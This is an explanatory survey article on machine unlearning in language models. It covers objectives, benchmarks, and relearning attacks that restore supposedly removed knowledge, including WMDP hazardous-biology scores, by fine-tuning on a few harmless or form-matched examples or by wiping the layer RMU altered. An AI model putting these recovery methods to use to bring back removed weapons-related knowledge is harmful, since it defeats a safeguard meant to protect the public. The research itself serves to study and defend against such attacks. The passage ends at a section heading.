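# How well unlearned knowledge stays removed from language models under repeated safety tuning and extraction attempts

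## What unlearning does and how its durability is measured

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some chosen part of its training data. Large language models learn to predict text from enormous collections of it, and they memorise some of that text. Developers sometimes have reason to remove some of what a model has learned. A private person may want her details deleted, or a publisher may object that the model recites passages of a novel. A developer may also want to remove a model's ability to troubleshoot steps in making a biological weapon before releasing it to the public.

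Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, trace much of the interest in unlearning to privacy law. They read the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act as requiring applications to delete information in training samples when users ask. Deleting a row from a database is not enough, because the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) may still encode it. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, add that deletion is yes-or-no under the law, whereas checking a model gives only degrees of confidence. They still consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, since a deletion request concerns specific, identifiable data. Hazardous knowledge is harder to unlearn because it is spread across many documents and much of it is also useful to virologists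 and network defenders.

The sure way to unlearn data is to train a new model from scratch on everything else. Zhang and colleagues call this the best approach in principle but often intractable because of the computation it takes. A company that receives deletion requests every week cannot retrain its model that often. Most methods in the literature therefore fine-tune the existing model, which means training it a little further on a small amount of data.

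The *forget set* is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the *retain set* is the data on which the model must keep performing well. The *never-trained reference* is a model trained the same way but without the forget set. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the unlearned model matches this reference.

The definition works best for privacy, where the forget set is a list of records and the retain set is the rest of the training data. It is harder to apply to hazardous knowledge. A developer who wants a model without expertise in dangerous virology can supply some papers on the subject, but a model trained without those papers would learn much of the same material from other sources. The proper reference would be a model trained on nothing about the subject, which is usually unavailable.

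### What the training objectives change

Three methods recur throughout the research on durability. In the formulas below, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is its answer in the forget set $D_F$. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to $y$ given $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the original model, whose weights stay frozen. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data set written beneath it.

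Gradient ascent, one of the most widely adopted methods according to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), runs ordinary training in reverse. Ordinary training raises the log-probability of the training text. Gradient ascent takes the same quantity on the forget set and minimises it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Gradient ascent moves the weights in whatever direction makes the forget-set answers less likely. Because the log-probability of an answer has no lower bound, an answer that is already very improbable can keep changing the weights as much as before. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general usefulness soon drops to zero and its output turns to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Many versions add a second term that rewards good predictions on the retain set. In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*,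 Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) raise the more fundamental objection that gradient ascent takes a new path instead of retracing the original training, which leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' repair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

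NPO lowers the probability of forget-set answers relative to the original model, and its updates weaken as the ratio $r=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ shrinks. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how soon they weaken. Differentiating the formula shows that each example contributes its gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r=1$, so the multiplier is 1 and NPO matches gradient ascent. With $\beta=1$, an answer that has become a hundred times less likely gets a multiplier of about 0.02. Weakening the updates this way helped Zhang and colleagues report the first reasonable results for forgetting half of a benchmark's training data, where earlier methods struggled with a tenth. It also means that the updates stop lowering an answer's probability once the answer is improbable, whether or not the information is gone from the weights.

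Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, and acts on the model's interior. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers (the activations, or hidden state) for the next layer to work from. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the objective as

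$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\big\|h^{(l)}_\theta(x)-c\,u\big\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_R}\big\|h^{(l)}_\theta(x)-h^{(l)}_{\text{ref}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where $h^{(l)}_\theta(x)$ is the hidden state at layer $l$, averaged over the text $x$; $h^{(l)}_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the original model's hidden state at that layer; $u$ is a fixed random direction of length one; $c$ sets how far along it to push; $D_R$ is the retain set; and $\alpha$ weighs the retain term against the forget term. RMU changes the early processing of forget-set text, so that the later layers receive something close to a fixed noise vector, while retain-set text passes through as before. Dang and colleagues show that this lowers the model's confidence in each next word, which is why its answers come out wrong or nonsensical.

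RMU may hide more knowledge than it deletes. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), it trains only a subset of the lower layers, and once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, it distorts the activations for everything after it. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes a significant part of RMU's effect to this injected noise rather than to a loss of knowledge.

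Gradient ascent and NPO change the probability of answers, and RMU changes the activations at one layer. None of the three formulas measures what knowledge remains in the weights, so a developer can optimize any of them without removing the facts.

Safety tuning can look similar to unlearning, but it aims to change how a model responds rather than what it knows. After the main training, developers teach the model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding refusals and penalising compliance. One common method, direct preference optimization, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so the developer specifies what the model should say. NPO uses the same formula without the preferred answer, so, as *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) states, it does not prescribe what the model should answer instead. The two approaches can overlap, since some unlearning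 methods fine-tune on "I don't know", which in practice is refusal training on a narrower set of questions.

Li and colleagues argue for unlearning on the grounds that an adversary who tricks a safety-tuned model out of refusing (a jailbreak) gets the knowledge it was withholding, whereas an unlearned model no longer has that knowledge. The argument is sound provided that unlearning has really removed it.

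### WMDP and TOFU

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, 1,273 of them on biology according to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025). Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions to cover knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of what a weapon-maker would need, while leaving out the most hazardous information. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

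Each question has four options, and the evaluator takes whichever of A, B, C and D the model rates most probable as its answer. The score is the percentage of correct answers, and random guessing would average 25%. The unlearning method uses a forget set of related documents, mainly biology papers and material from code repositories, and a retain set of general text from Wikipedia, but not the questions themselves. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this setup.

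An earlier version of the WMDP paper had 4,157 questions and used CUT, a predecessor of RMU that pushed activations toward a "novice" direction instead of a random one. In that version's example of successful unlearning on the benchmark, Zephyr-7B, a small open model, fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity, while its score on MMLU, a broad academic exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, Li and colleagues report large drops on the MMLU topics closest to the targeted knowledge, virology and computer security.

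The paper describes the new scores as near random, which is fair for cybersecurity but a little generous for biology. A model guessing blindly on that version's 1,520 biology questions would score within about two points of 25% in 95% of attempts. 25% is also not an exact floor, because a damaged model that always picks the same letter scores whatever share of the correct answers have that letter.

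A bigger difficulty is interpreting a low score at all. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low WMDP score likely lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use. That inference is good for an unmodified model. But unlearning is meant to lower such scores, so applying the inference afterward assumes that a low score still reflects missing knowledge, which is the point in dispute.

*TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), provides the missing reference model by using invented facts. The researchers had the language model GPT-4 write biographies of 200 fictional authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, and fine-tuned ordinary models on all 4,000 pairs. Because these authors appear nowhere else, the researchers know exactly where the knowledge came from. With little compute, they can also make a reference model that was never trained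 on the authors to be forgotten, by fine-tuning a second copy on only the retained authors. The forget set is 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, or 40, 200 or 400 questions.

The main score starts from a *truth ratio*. For a question $q$, let $\tilde a$ be a paraphrase of the correct answer, let $A$ be a set of five wrong answers in the same format, and let $|a|$ be the length of an answer in tokens (word fragments). Then

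$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a\in A}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The exponents adjust for length, because longer answers otherwise tend to have lower probabilities. The ratio is low when a model has learned the fact, because it assigns the true answer a much higher probability than the false ones, and near one when the model has no preference. Maini and colleagues compute the ratio for every forget-set question on both the unlearned model and the never-trained reference, then compare the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether two samples could have come from the same source. The test's p-value is the *forget quality*. If it is below 0.05, the unlearned model is distinguishable from the reference and unlearning has failed. *Model utility* is a separate measure, the harmonic mean of nine scores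 on the retained authors, real authors and general facts, so a very low score on any one of them sharply lowers the result.

TOFU has no chance level like WMDP's 25%, so the closest equivalent is a model's score before it is fine-tuned on the author biographies. On ROUGE, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording a model reproduces, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before fine-tuning and 0.98 after, while the smaller Phi-1.5 scored 0.44 and 0.87. Much of the overlap comes from repeating the question's wording. An unlearned model with a ROUGE of 0.4 may therefore retain nothing from the biographies.

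In Maini and colleagues' first trials, none of four simple methods, including gradient ascent, reached a p-value of 0.05 on the 1% forget set, even after ten passes over the data. Later methods score far higher, but a high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and with 40 questions it can miss real ones. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested four newer methods, including NPO and RMU, on the same set. Several reached a forget quality above 0.91. Yet when a second model rephrased the questions adversarially, between 72.8% and 84.3% of the responses leaked forgotten content, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. The exact percentages are uncertain because the bar for a leak was low and a manual check of ten responses agreed with the automatic verdict in seven. These problems are not enough to explain the wide gap between the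 forget quality scores and the leak rates.

Shankar and colleagues also conclude that the field's main benchmarks, including MUSE, measure changes in behaviour well but cannot certify that knowledge has been removed.

### Suppression, removal and the relearning test

A model can score low after unlearning because the knowledge was suppressed or because it was removed. In *suppression*, the model no longer produces the knowledge, but its weights still contain it. In *removal*, the weights no longer contain it, so recovering it takes as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it.

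To test whether a model meets the second definition, researchers can fine-tune it and the never-trained reference on the same text with the same settings, then compare how fast each learns the facts. Fine-tuning an unlearned model to bring back the forgotten knowledge is called a *relearning attack*, and the reference shows how much of the apparent recovery is ordinary learning. If $T_U$ and $T_R$ are the numbers of training steps that the unlearned model and the reference need to reach a given score, a ratio $T_R/T_U$ near 1 suggests removal, and a ratio well above 1 suggests suppression.

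Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option test of certain facts. Its developer has two versions, A and B, that have been through unlearning to remove those facts, and a reference model that was never trained on them. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Fine-tuning steps | Never-trained reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the attack) | 25% | 26% | 26% |
| 50 | 29% | 58% | 30% |
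| 100 | 35% | 65% | 35% |
| 200 | 48% | 69% | 47% |
| 400 | 65% | 70% | 65% |

Before the attack, models A and B both score at chance, so a benchmark run only at this point would rank them equal. After 50 steps, A has regained most of what it lost, while B has learned about as much as a reference model starting from nothing. The reference needs 400 steps to reach 65% and A needs only 100, a ratio of 4, which shows that A was suppressing the facts. B needs as many steps as the reference, a ratio of 1.

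By step 400 all three models, including the reference, score at least 65%. The training text contained the answers, so any competent model would eventually learn them, and the final row alone doesn't show that unlearning failed in A or B. Recovery is evidence that the knowledge was only suppressed when it takes less training than the reference model needs to learn the same answers.

Li and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) to pick out the right answers inside models unlearned with CUT. The probes did only slightly better than chance, so they inferred that CUT does more than mask the information. They also concede that CUT does not prevent relearning in openly released models. The two findings are compatible, since a fact that a simple classifier cannot read from the activations may still be in the weights in a form that a little training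 restores. But relearning does not prove that the information was only suppressed, unless a model never trained on the material would have learned it more slowly.

A model that has been damaged and learns everything poorly will also be slow to relearn the forgotten facts, so a ratio below 1 should make experimenters suspicious. The result also holds only for the fine-tuning they tried, and another data set or learning rate might bring the facts back sooner. The test can therefore show that the facts were only suppressed, but any finding that they were removed is provisional. For real hazardous knowledge, experimenters lack the reference and have to use substitutes.

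Barez and colleagues warn that a model that has truly lost a piece of hazardous knowledge might work it out again from harmless knowledge it kept, much as a programmer can assemble an exploit from ordinary coding concepts. No relearning test on individual facts would catch this. They also hold that the fine-tuning used in current unlearning methods typically masks capabilities rather than eliminating them, and later inspections of many unlearned models support this claim.

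### What an attacker can reach

How much suppression matters depends on what the attacker can do with the model.

An attacker with *questions only* sends prompts and reads the replies, perhaps with the probabilities attached. The developer keeps the weights, can watch the traffic and can close the account. Suppression may be enough to stop a casual user, though Gupta and colleagues' rephrased questions suggest it is weak against a persistent one. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for a string of text that would make the model answer. The search succeeded in under 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, a larger open model, but the version unlearned with CUT still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours on one high-end chip. They tried only two questions, one from biology and one from cybersecurity, so this is weak evidence. The search also computes gradients from the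 model's weights, which an attacker limited to questions does not have.

*Fine-tuning through a provider* gives the attacker more access. Many companies let customers upload training examples and then serve them a customised model without handing over the weights. This makes a relearning attack possible, but the developer still controls the model and can screen the uploaded data. Li and colleagues propose that the developer also unlearn the hazardous material again after the customer's fine-tuning, before serving the model. They would reserve the model with its full knowledge for approved users whose identity and purpose the provider has verified.

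With *full weights*, the attacker has a copy of the model. He can fine-tune it on anything, for as long as he can pay for the computation, and can read or alter its activations directly. Shankar and colleagues, who sort attackers into black-box, gray-box and white-box, say that most published evaluations still assume the weakest attacker. Their black-box category matches questions only and white-box matches full weights, but their gray-box attacker knows facts about the model, such as its architecture or that it has undergone unlearning, and may not have access to a fine-tuning service.

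Barez and colleagues single out relearning as a serious problem for open-weight models and for closed models that customers can fine-tune, because small amounts of training data, sometimes harmless and unrelated, can bring hazardous knowledge back. The problem is harder for open-weight models. The provider of a closed model can respond to a leak by retraining the model, filtering requests or withdrawing the fine-tuning service. A developer can do none of this for a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) on other people's machines, and attackers can use any technique discovered later on it. The unlearning therefore has to last for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Barez and colleagues judge that existing methods for resisting such tampering sacrifice a great deal of efficiency, stability or performance on harmless tasks.

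## Recovery by fine-tuning on harmless text

When an attacker fine-tunes an unlearned model on the forget set, the model may simply be learning the facts again. In *benign relearning*, the attacker fine-tunes on harmless text that omits the forgotten facts, so any facts that return were almost certainly already in the weights. This attack is also easier to carry out, because the attacker doesn't need to obtain dangerous material, and harder for a company that runs a fine-tuning service to detect.

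### Ten examples from the retain set

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* gave an early demonstration in 2024. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Princeton attacked three versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the publicly available RMU checkpoint. They trained the second with NPO, adding a term for the retain set because plain NPO soon ruined the model. The third had only safety tuning. They used direct preference optimization to teach it to refuse questions on the forget-set topics, but did not train it to refuse other harmful requests, so that the comparison with the unlearned models would be fair.

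They then fine-tuned each version with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. The training text came from the forget set, the retain set or Wikipedia, in amounts from 5 to 1,000 examples. The Wikipedia articles were less likely than the forget-set papers to teach the model about the test questions. Before any unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on the biology questions in WMDP.

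| WMDP biology score | RMU | NPO | Safety tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After 5 forget-set examples (best run) | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples reversed 92% of the drop produced by RMU, 66% of the drop produced by NPO and 80% of the drop produced by safety tuning. Scores on the general exam MMLU fell by less than two points. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three versions recovered completely. The ten-example attack requires a copy of the weights and only about thirty small updates to them, so almost anyone who can run the model could carry it out.

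Cybersecurity scores also recovered. Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples raised the RMU model's score from 27.7% to 41.7% and the NPO model's from 32.7% to 40.0%, compared with 42.6% for the original model. The original model's score was low, so there was less accuracy to lose and regain, and the researchers treat these figures as noisier.

The researchers describe the ten examples as unrelated to the hazardous knowledge, which is a little strong because the biology retain set consists of other biology papers. For the NPO and safety-tuned models, they had also turned those papers into multiple-choice questions formatted like the test, so the fine-tuning may have reminded these models how to answer such questions. But they trained the RMU model on text from the papers themselves, and it recovered the most, so practice with the format can't be the whole explanation.

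In this test, fine-tuning undid RMU more completely than refusal training, which counts against Li and colleagues' claim that unlearning protects better than refusals do. NPO was the most resistant, and the researchers took this as a sign that it might change the model more deeply than the other two methods. NPO also reduced general ability more than RMU did, lowering the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, compared with 57.1% for RMU. The team could also restore much of the models' lost score on the targeted knowledge by editing their activations, without further training.

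### Public text about the same subject

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, studied what an attacker could do with text that anyone can find or generate. They were dissatisfied with earlier relearning tests, including one in which a model was fine-tuned on the first three Harry Potter novels and then asked questions that those novels answer. In their own tests, the relearning text could be related to the subject of a question but could not contain its answer.

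In their clearest experiment, which used copyrighted prose, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* until it could recite them, and then made it unlearn them. To recover the paragraphs, they fine-tuned the model on at least a thousand words of general information, written by GPT-4, about the series and its three main characters, such as their birthdays, wands and relationships with one another. None of the wording came from the eight paragraphs. They then gave the model the first half of each of fifteen 80-word passages and measured how closely its continuation matched the real second half, using ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1.

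A similar attack on WMDP started from 15 questions. GPT-4 wrote general paragraphs about the things those questions mention, and a second pass filtered out any answers. The model then answered 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 graded its written replies from 1 to 10.

| Unlearning method | Harry Potter: unlearned | Harry Potter: relearned | WMDP: unlearned | WMDP: relearned |
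|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.19 | 0.78 | 1.27 | 6.20 |
| Gradient difference | 0.23 | 0.53 | 1.29 | 6.13 |
| KL minimisation | 0.01 | 0.51 | 2.19 | 6.14 |
| NPO | 0.03 | 0.72 | 1.29 | 4.97 |
| SCRUB | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1.06 | 5.87 |

Before unlearning, the models scored 0.84 on Harry Potter and 5.92 on WMDP. The WMDP figures are for Zephyr-7B. Llama-3-8B started lower, at 3.69, and returned to between 3.03 and 4.00. Gradient difference and KL minimisation both use gradient ascent. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, while KL minimisation adds a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that set. SCRUB alternates between pushing predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and pulling them back toward the original model's on the retain set.

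The Harry Potter results are strong evidence that fine-tuning on harmless text can restore unlearned knowledge. After gradient ascent had supposedly removed the passages, fine-tuning on a thousand words of trivia let the model recite most of them again. In one case, the relearned model reproduced a whole clause about letters from Harry's friends word for word, where the unlearned model had produced only repeated syllables, but in another it mixed up pieces of different passages.

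The WMDP figures are harder to interpret because unlearning had damaged these models' general abilities. On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary conversational questions, Zephyr-7B scored 7.33 out of 10 before unlearning. Gradient ascent lowered this to 4.7 and gradient difference to 1.1, and relearning brought both back to at least 7. Part of the gain on WMDP therefore comes from the models regaining the ability to write sentences. The grader may also give some credit for a fluent, general reply. Three of the relearned models scored higher than the original on hazardous questions, although they are unlikely to have known more than the original did.

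Multiple-choice scores are less open to this doubt because fluent writing doesn't raise them. After gradient ascent the model scored 24.7%, which is chance. Fine-tuning on the general paragraphs raised the score to 47.8%, and fine-tuning on the same kind of material in German raised it to 43.8%. Gibberish left it at 25.1%, so the recovery depended on something about the subject matter.

Hu and colleagues also qualify the earlier RMU result. Their attack raised an RMU model's multiple-choice score from 30.9% to 48.1%, close to the original 51.8%. But its written answers barely improved, from 1.89 to 2.24, and were mostly one token repeated. A model that can only pick the right letter is of little use to an attacker who wants instructions. When the researchers wiped the layer that RMU had scrambled and then fine-tuned the model, its written answers rose to 4.84, though its multiple-choice score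 reached only 40.3%. This version requires full access to the weights and knowledge of which layer to wipe.

### Why text without the answers can work

Most unlearning methods penalise the forget set one token at a time. Hu and colleagues write the general form as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=2}^{|x|}\ell(x_i\mid x_{<i},\theta)$$

where $x$ is a forget-set text of $|x|$ tokens, $x_i$ is its $i$-th token, $x_{<i}$ is everything before that token, and $\ell$ is the quantity that the method reduces, such as the log-probability in gradient ascent. Training on this lowers the probability of every token given the text before it. Hu and colleagues argue that it leaves the associations between different parts of the text intact, so that a model which recovers one part may recover the rest.

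In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of first names, some of which repeated the pair "Anthony Mark". They then made the model unlearn a set of lists containing the pair, until it never produced "Anthony Mark". Next they fine-tuned it on fragments of those lists that stopped at "Anthony", so that "Mark" did not appear in the fine-tuning text. As the model became more likely to produce "Anthony", it also became more likely to follow it with "Mark".

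Recovery depended on how strongly the original training had linked the two names. After 17 relearning steps, the pair came back for all 100 test prompts if it had occurred seven times in each training list, for 23 if it had occurred three times, and for none if it had occurred once. Recovery also depended on the relearning text. English lists ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, lists of English female names 20% of the time, and gibberish 9% of the time.

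Unlearning may have suppressed both names by changing the same weights, so reversing the changes for one name partly reversed them for the other. If so, the same mechanism would explain the Harry Potter result. Training on facts about Ron and Hermione would reverse the changes affecting those names, and the model could again produce the sentences it had memorised around them.

The researchers found a similar effect on TOFU, using only part of the forget set. They used gradient ascent to unlearn ten invented authors from the small model Phi-1.5, and then fine-tuned it on questions and answers that mentioned just one book by each author. They then tested whether the model could name the authors' other books. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after heavier unlearning. This resembles a held-out facts test, in which the attacker supplies some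 forgotten facts and asks for others.

More fine-tuning did not always recover more knowledge. For one author, the model gave a wrong title after 15 relearning steps and the right one, *Le Petit Sultan*, after 30. After 48, it produced a made-up variation on the title in the relearning text. An evaluator who tested the model only at the end of training would have concluded that unlearning had removed the correct title.

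### Shared topic or shared sentence form

Hu and colleagues' experiments suggest that relearning text works better the closer it is to the forgotten material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that shared sentence form matters more than a shared subject.

Yoon and colleagues began with BLUR, a benchmark that ranked relearning texts by how close their topic was to the unlearned material. In its results, the closest texts recovered the most. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, the texts were passages about Harry himself, passages about wizards and magic in general, and *lorem ipsum* filler. BLUR measured recovery after one pass through each text, so longer texts gave the model more updates. When Yoon and colleagues allowed every text the same number of updates and took the best score at any point, most of the advantage of the on-topic text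 disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even the filler did about as well. They measured recovery by ROUGE-L overlap with the original model's answers, which also rises when a damaged model returns to normal phrasing, so the filler may have restored fewer facts than its score suggests.

To separate topic from form, they turned to TOFU. They unlearned ten authors from a Llama-2-7B-chat model that had learned all 200, using gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB in turn. The targets were the questions that ask for an author's full name given a birthplace and date of birth. They then prepared two relearning sets:

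- The *topic set* has other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born or which prizes they won.
- The *form set* asks for full names in the same wording as the targets, but only for authors whom the model was supposed to remember.

They checked the difference with a similarity score based on edit distance. For two texts $s_1$ and $s_2$,

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

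where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and $|s|$ is the length of a text in characters. Identical texts score 1. The form set averaged 0.45 against the targets and the topic set 0.23. Two measures based on grammar agreed on the order.

In Yoon and colleagues' table, the topic set recovered no names after 11, 23, 35 or 47 updates. The form set recovered 20% of them after 11 updates, 80% after 23, and 70% after both 35 and 47. The topic set's failure is especially surprising because its questions contain the authors' names, while the form set never mentions any of these people. One topic-set question gives an author's full name and asks for his birthplace, which is nearly the target question in reverse.

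Yoon and colleagues explain this by splitting each answer into *template* tokens, the stock phrasing that many answers share, and *keyword* tokens, here the name itself. They compare the model's average loss on each:

$$\text{loss ratio}=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{template}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{keyword}}}$$

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning. Loss is high when the model gives the tokens low probability, so the rise means that unlearning suppressed the phrasing more than the name. All the target answers open in much the same way, so every example makes that opening less likely, while each name appears in only a few examples. The model ends up unable to begin the answer. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening words, the unlearned model completed about 90% of the answers with the right name. Fine-tuning on the form set teaches the model to begin such answers again, after which it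 can also give the names.

This fits the experiment with "Anthony" and "Mark" better than the disagreement over topic suggests. In both cases, unlearning had blocked the words that lead up to the fact, and training on those words was enough to recover it. Whether the text that recovers a fact shares a topic or a sentence form with the forget set may depend on which words the unlearning suppressed.

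The claim that form matters more than topic has weaker support outside TOFU. TOFU's target questions all follow one pattern, which maximizes the possible effect of sentence form. Yoon and colleagues repeated the test on Harry Potter knowledge that Llama-2-7B had learned in its ordinary training. Training on ten trivia questions about other fictional worlds, in the same form as the targets, restored much more of this knowledge than training on a Harry Potter passage that answered half the target questions. But the ten target questions again shared a common form. Yoon and colleagues also ran a test on WMDP, using sentences from a biochemistry paper in the forget set with the key terms replaced by nonsense. Training on these sentences nearly restored the original score within about 24 updates. The sentences still named the enzyme that the paper was about, though, so they shared its topic as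 well as its grammar.

The recovery from Hu and colleagues' German text is also hard to explain by form. The text shared a subject with the English test questions but little of their wording, yet it recovered most of what the English text did. The safest conclusion is that topic alone often isn't enough to explain recovery, and that form can be decisive when the forget set is repetitive. Lists of personal records, the most natural target for unlearning, tend to be very repetitive.

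This makes screening harder for companies that offer fine-tuning. Yoon and colleagues point out that a provider might block uploads that mention the people whose data it has removed, but would have no obvious reason to refuse questions about other people. They also found that LoRA, which takes much less computation than updating all the weights, recovered the names faster.

### Whether the fine-tuning taught the facts anew

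To rule out ordinary learning, two of the three studies gave the same fine-tuning to a model that had never learned the facts.

| Test | Unlearned model after fine-tuning | Comparison model after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Invented book titles, 30 updates | 40% | 0% |
| Harry Potter passages, gradient ascent | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Invented authors' names, form set, 23 updates | 80% | 0% |
| WMDP biology, RMU, 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | No comparison model |
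| WMDP written answers, gradient ascent | 6.2 out of 10 | No comparison model |

Yoon and colleagues have the best control, a model trained on the other 190 TOFU authors but never on the ten to be forgotten. It recovered no names from either relearning set, even after 47 updates, while the unlearned model recovered a fifth of them after 11 updates. The relearning text therefore cannot have taught the names in the form that the test required.

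For the book titles, Hu and colleagues used a rougher control, a Phi-1.5 that had never been trained on TOFU. It might fail simply because it had not been trained on the question format, although it is hard to see how any model could guess an invented title that its training text leaves out. Their Harry Potter control is persuasive, because an ordinary Llama-2-7B scored 0.14 on the passages both before and after training on the general information about the characters. Three of the five unlearned models had scored 0.03 or less before relearning, so they were much worse at continuing the text than a model never trained on it, even though the passages were still in their weights.

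None of the three studies had a comparison model for its WMDP tests, so the argument that the unlearned models still had the knowledge depends on the choice of fine-tuning text. After fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples, the RMU model answered about 400 more of the 1,273 biology questions correctly. Ten extracts from biology papers can't contain 400 answers, especially since the benchmark's designers had kept the hazardous papers out of that set.

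That rules out the possibility that the model learned the answers during the attack, but it doesn't show that all of the recovered score reflects hazardous knowledge. A model that knows general biology well would get some WMDP questions right without having read the forget set. RMU may have blocked that general knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge, in which case the fine-tuning would have restored both. Without a reference model, we can't tell how much of the 61.6% comes from each.

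### Paraphrasing the forget set

If stock phrasing in the forget set misdirects unlearning, one remedy is to remove it. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each target question in several ways, leaving the answers unchanged. They discarded rewrites that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another, then ran gradient ascent on the rest. For example, one question about a full name became a statement that someone born in a certain city on a certain day later became a known author, followed by a request for the name. The rewriting lowered the average similarity between the form set and the forget set from 0.45 to 0.22.

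With the varied questions, the loss ratio settled near 1, meaning that unlearning suppressed the names about as much as the phrasing. After 50 steps of this unlearning, fine-tuning on the form set never recovered any names, whereas it soon recovered them after unlearning on the original questions. Supplying the opening of the answer produced the right name 30% of the time after 25 unlearning steps and never after that. Paraphrases from the smaller open model Llama-3-8B worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's, so the questions can be varied cheaply.

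Unlearning with the varied forget set also did less harm to the knowledge the model was supposed to keep, because the names disappeared after fewer steps. ROUGE on the retained authors rose from a very poor 0.10 with the original forget set to 0.41 with the varied one. But 0.41 is close to the 0.36 that Maini and colleagues measured for a Llama-2-7B that had not been trained on any of the TOFU authors, so the model had probably lost much of its knowledge of the other 190 as well. General damage alone doesn't explain why it resisted relearning, since the model unlearned on the original questions was more damaged and still recovered the names. Even so, the method keeps too little of the retain set to be ready for use.

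The attack in this test also used the old wording, while the remedy worked by rephrasing the forget set to move it away from that wording. An attacker who guesses this could write harmless questions in many different styles. A fairer test would fine-tune the model on questions about other authors that are worded like the new paraphrases. The comparison also covers only a handful of names, and hazardous knowledge does not come as a list of questions that a developer can rephrase.

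The attacks on RMU and NPO date from 2024, and all three studies used small models, with no more than about eight billion weights. The weakness has persisted, at least in older methods. In Yoon and colleagues' 2026 experiments, models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB, which all date from 2024 or earlier, still recovered forgotten names after fine-tuning on harmless text. These failures do not necessarily extend to methods built to resist relearning. Early evidence on those methods was mixed. In 2024, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* noted that one of them, TAR, could prevent some fine-tuning attacks but had no effect on others.

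## Recovery of facts the attacker never supplied

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless text raises its WMDP score, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from hazardous knowledge. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a more direct test, the held-out facts test. The attacker fine-tunes the model on some of the facts it should have forgotten, and an evaluator then tests it on other such facts that can't be inferred from those used in fine-tuning.

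### Why success means the facts were still in the weights

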